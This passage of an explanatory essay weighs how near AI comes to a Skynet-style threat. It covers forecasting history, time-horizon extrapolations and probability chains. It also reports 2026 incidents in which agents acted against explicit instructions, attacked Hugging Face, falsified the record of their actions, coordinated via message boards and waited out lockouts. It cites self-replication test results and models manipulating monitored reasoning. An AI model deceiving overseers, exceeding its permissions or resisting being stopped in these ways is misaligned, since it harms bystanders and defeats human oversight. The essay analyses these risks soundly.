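Some reports of rogue machines have not held up. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports ordinary explanations for three of the failures: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

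### How close this comes to Skynet

The incidents of 2026 partly meet the condition about purposes, because large numbers of agents acted against explicit instructions on real networks and harmed people who had nothing to do with the tests.

The agents showed no sign of hatred. Their reasons concerned scores, tasks and other agents, and Hugging Face was just a place that might hold useful files. This fits the indifferent machine of the serious argument much better than the malevolent one in films. No published account mentions an agent that controlled weapons.

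The agents also had no plan for a future beyond the test. Their project outlasted individual agents, because one with little working time left handed its notes to another with more. But the project lasted days, and its purpose was to pass an exam. The agents didn't show the patience Bostrom warned about either. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, although a scorer that read the full record would have seen both the actions and the reasoning.

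People stopped the agents, but slowly. On 12 July many of them, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process had ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those detected that their passwords no longer worked and waited for access to return. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Its engineers had wiped an earlier message board at the start of the month, but new agents built another within days of the restart. No agent had survived the wipe, but OpenAI had started fresh copies of the same models on similar tasks, and they behaved in the same way.

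A machine that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, check whether models could do this by dividing the job into parts such as obtaining computing power, acquiring a copy of the model's weights, and keeping the new copy running. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model then available had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

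The institute added that a real attempt would probably fail and that it had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. A model would have to complete every part in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were five parts and it had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), even before allowing for people trying to stop it. The tests also used simplified settings.

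These results are older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so present models may well do better. A copy of a leading model would still need many expensive AI chips to run, and the owner of those chips could notice it and cut the power.

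## How soon: the arguments and the forecasts, 2016 to 2026

How soon a machine could meet all five conditions depends partly on how fast AI improves. Researchers have been predicting that for decades, so it is possible to check how accurate they have been.

Their best-known mistake was about Go, where AlphaGo won about a decade earlier than most of them had expected. Forecasts improved once its win over the European champion became public. In the week of the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two websites that collect predictions from the public, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Predicting an event a few days ahead, with a recent result to go on, is much easier than predicting it a decade ahead.

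### How the 2016 survey did

In May and June 2016, soon after the match, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey about the future of their field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their estimates of how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do each of 32 tasks. The table converts some of these estimates into dates.

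| Task | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Professional level in 2019, but not this standard by February 2023 |
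| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Very probably possible by April 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Nearly achieved in December 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2059 | Possibly close |

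In April 2026 a humanoid robot from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in less time than the human world record, Associated Press (2026) reported. It finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control, and a remote-controlled robot of the same model took 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The winner averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, which is faster than anyone has run that distance.

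The mathematics forecasts were wrong by much more. The Putnam is a six-hour contest for undergraduates in North America. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's own account, reports that its program solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. Eight correct answers earn at most 80 of 120 points, and MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* gives the best human score as 110. The program was therefore too slow to match the best student, but it came close about 24 years ahead of the forecast. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so others can confirm that they are correct without relying on the company.

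In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The survey asked about an AI that routinely chooses and proves its own theorems. Even if the proof holds up, it falls short of that, because a person took part and people had chosen the problem long before. Still, 2059 now looks much too late.

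In February 2023 Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, marked all 32 forecasts. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the respondents had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy on which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore called fairly good. That seems generous, because giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known beforehand that 31% was the right share. But when Levermore shuffled the respondents' dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did know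 something about which tasks would come first.

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster at writing text and code than researchers had predicted, and more slowly at games and robotics. The researchers made their predictions soon after a program won at Go, which may have made them too hopeful about games.

Scoring such forecasts takes judgement. Levermore counted the Atari task as unachieved, but *Atari early* argues that a well-funded laboratory could probably have done it years before the forecast date. The survey had asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, while Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly done. The phrase "all Atari games" is also vague.

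Wording mattered even more for forecasts of when machines could do all human work. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Another group, asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, gave that a 50% chance within 122 years. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the two answers should have been almost the same. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Differences this large suggest that few respondents had a settled view.

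### Robots and cars that came late

Forecasts have often been too early as well as too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had predicted a computer chess champion by 1968, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla launched its first small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Google's project, now called Waymo, has carried paying passengers in cars with no driver since 2020, but only in the areas it has chosen.

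These forecasts failed because a car that handles 99% of a journey is still far from finished. In a made-up example, a car that meets one unusual situation every 100 kilometres and copes with 99% of them fails about once in 10,000 kilometres. At 15,000 kilometres a year, its driver would need rescuing more than once a year, and a fleet of a million such cars would fail about 4,000 times a day. Moving from 99% to 99.99% can take longer than reaching 99% did.

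Oren Etzioni, who had played down AlphaGo's win, later proposed fully self-driving cars as one of several warning signs that general AI was close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary, also lists AI doctors and limited tests of conversation. Language models passed many of the language tests while driverless taxis still covered only parts of some cities. A sceptic who waited for self-driving cars would have missed most of the progress towards AI that can handle many kinds of task.

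### What did the experts believe?

Etzioni was also central to a dispute about whether researchers feared AI at all. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn on surveys that he and Müller conducted with four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later described the surveys in full. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of a machine that could do most human jobs.

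In March 2016 Etzioni had one question sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In September he published the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

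In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was plainly worried, although he had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey, and more than half of the respondents from a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also objected that a distant danger can still deserve attention now, as climate change does. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

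Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comment that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and agreed with his critics that the press had misrepresented Bostrom.

Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because asking people about dates can't show what they think of the danger. Grace and colleagues asked about both that same summer, and their results gave each side some support. Their median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and about 70% thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

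### Did AlphaGo Zero show that AI could leap ahead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could by repeatedly improving itself, a process they called "foom". Hanson expected many companies to improve AI, each adding specialised parts and knowledge.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed the best human players after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took it as evidence for his side of the debate. The program didn't need centuries of human knowledge about Go, and played better without it. It was also simpler than earlier versions, and a single laboratory had built it without a market of specialised suppliers. He was also impressed that programs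 had gone from being no match for professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement he had predicted.

Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if general ability needed slow work in one field after another, a program with no general ability should not have advanced this way.

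Hanson replied that computer science had always had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more useful tool, but expected a system as capable as a whole economy to need complex combinations of many tools. To test this, he suggested looking at how complex the broadest existing systems are, rather than how simple one narrow system is. He had estimated that broad human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

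In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also named evidence that would change his mind, such as single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. He suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted large language models well. The models use one general method across law, code and mathematics, which counts against Hanson's expectation of many specialised parts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, also favours Yudkowsky on Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering facts by hand. He had dismissed most of it, and today's models don't use it.

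But language models depend on human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 within about three months of one another. So far, the evidence favours Yudkowsky on general methods and Hanson on shared progress. It doesn't settle their main disagreement, which was about what would happen if AI took over AI research.

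### The case that progress will speed up

METR originally estimated that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster with more recent models. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The forecasting group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years.

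AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kahn describes these as days of research output, but OpenAI's figure measures effort, and an agent-workday might produce much less than a day's worth of useful results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

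According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

If faster AI research produces better AI, and that AI speeds up research further, doubling times could keep shrinking. The table starts with a four-month doubling and shows what happens over two years if each later doubling takes as long as the one before, 10% less time or 10% more.

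| Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 8.7 | About 400 times |
| The same | 6 | 64 times |
| 10% longer | 4.9 | About 30 times |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to no more than 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore predicts infinite ability after 40 months, which can't happen, so something else must eventually determine the rate of growth. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish these three cases. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this disagreement one of the main weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons.

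### The case for delay

AI may be improving more slowly at real work than test scores suggest. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents working inside their companies. The tasks these agents could reliably complete were much shorter than the trend implied. From June to October, the length of the tasks that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's chart had predicted. Naam attributes the gap to testers choosing tasks that software can score, which are tidier than most real work.

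This is the best current evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it has two weaknesses. Staff choose what to give an agent and may assign messier work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Kahn reports that, according to OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

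Work that AI can't speed up also limits the whole. If s is the share of the original time spent on such work, and AI does the rest k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose 20% of a project consists of waiting for experiments and meetings, and AI does the other 80% ten times as fast. The whole project then goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. For robots, the share that AI doesn't speed up is probably larger, since people have to build hardware, wait for parts and let machines handle real objects at real speed. Faster software can reduce this share by improving simulators, but a simulator still needs measurements of the objects it simulates.

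Electricity is another limit. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a training run draws 200 megawatts and each new generation of AI needs five times as much. Three generations later, one run would draw 25,000 megawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors. Better chips and methods would reduce the power needed, and companies have found large savings before. But power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build.

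People may also decide to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. One reason is that developers check a model partly by reading its written reasoning, and newer models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without it. He expected progress to depend increasingly on how far developers could trust their monitoring. But he also thought the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. Kahn points out that this is circular, because the remedy for dangerous AI would then be more powerful AI.

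### What the current forecasts predict

Forecasts for "general AI" differ by more than twenty years, but many of them concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire every human one than have the best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, language puzzles and a school maths exam, and learns a hard Atari game | August 2028 |
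| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a longer conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: forecasters with strong records | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |

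The AI Futures forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress much, moved earlier during 2026. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher in the table would arrive before 2029. By November, after METR's estimate, he and all his co-authors thought the researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

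Others thought the reaction excessive. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thought it a mistake to ignore the possibility. He reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that general AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The institute has also said its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating recent progress on AI tests.

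AI Impacts used the 2016 survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence again in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of reaching it moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the two. In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so they did not rule out a near date even though their central estimate was much later.

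Definitions explain only part of the gap. AI could in principle replace AI researchers in 2027 and still be unable to repair a boiler in 2040. But people who expect AI to replace researchers soon often think it would then quickly solve robotics too, while people who expect a delay think building factories and running physical experiments would slow it down.

### Extending the time horizons

METR's results make it easy to calculate a date for an AI that can do a month of work:

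months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

In March 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, requires a 10.4-fold increase (3.4 doublings) from 16 hours, or a 56-fold increase (5.8 doublings) from 3 hours.

| Success rate | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
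|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 months: spring 2027 | 24 months: early 2028 |
| 80% | 23 months: early 2028 | 41 months: summer 2029 |

Requiring 80% success therefore delays the result by about as much as the slower doubling time does. The true dates could also be earlier, since 16 hours was METR's lower bound.

None of these dates is a forecast of a robot uprising. Being able to do a month of programming does not give a system a weapon, a body or a reason to attack anyone. A war would also involve many long tasks, most of them against people trying to make the machine fail. If a plan needs 12 month-long tasks to succeed in a row, an AI with a 50% chance at each would complete it about once in 4,000 attempts. At 80%, it would succeed about 7% of the time. An AI that notices and repairs its own failures would do better. Longer horizons also matter because they may lead people to leave AI systems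 unsupervised for longer.

### Multiplying the five conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to a catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The steps included people being able to build AI that plans and understands its situation by 2070, having strong reasons to build it, and finding safe versions much harder to build than unsafe ones. His estimates were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe. He later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

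The next table uses the same method to calculate the chance that any AI will meet all five conditions at the same time by 2040. The percentages are invented to show how the calculation works, and each is the chance that a condition holds if the ones above it do.

| Condition | Cautious reader | Alarmed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 50% | 90% |
| Physical reach | 20% | 70% |
| Access to force | 20% | 60% |
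| Purposes contrary to instructions | 10% | 50% |
| Ability to continue when people try to stop it | 10% | 60% |
| All five | 0.02% | 11% |

The cautious reader ends up at 1 in 5,000 and the alarmed reader at about 1 in 9, although none of their individual answers sounds absurd. With these figures, breadth accounts for the smallest part of the difference. If the cautious reader accepted the alarmed reader's 90% for breadth, the total would rise only from 0.02% to 0.036%. Most of the forecasts in the previous table are about breadth, so a reader could accept the fastest of them and still think a Terminator scenario very unlikely.

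One objection is that the conditions are linked. An AI with great breadth might talk officials into giving it access to weapons, or copy itself before anyone noticed a problem. Carlsmith's method allows for this by estimating each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but it is easy to forget that and judge each condition on its own. Suppose the cautious reader decides that an AI with the other properties would have an 80% chance of getting access to force, and the same chance of surviving attempts to stop it. The total rises 32-fold, to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64%.

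Yudkowsky and others also object that long chains of steps tend to produce numbers that are too low. People rarely give a step 99%, even when it is nearly certain, so adding steps lowers the result. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while ten give 11%, and whoever writes the list chooses the number of steps. A chain also covers only one route. For example, an AI without robots could start a nuclear war through false warnings, and the table would count that as a failure of physical reach.

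Detailed stories also cause the opposite error. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken former philosophy student named Linda. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. A film about Skynet can lead people to make the same mistake, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.
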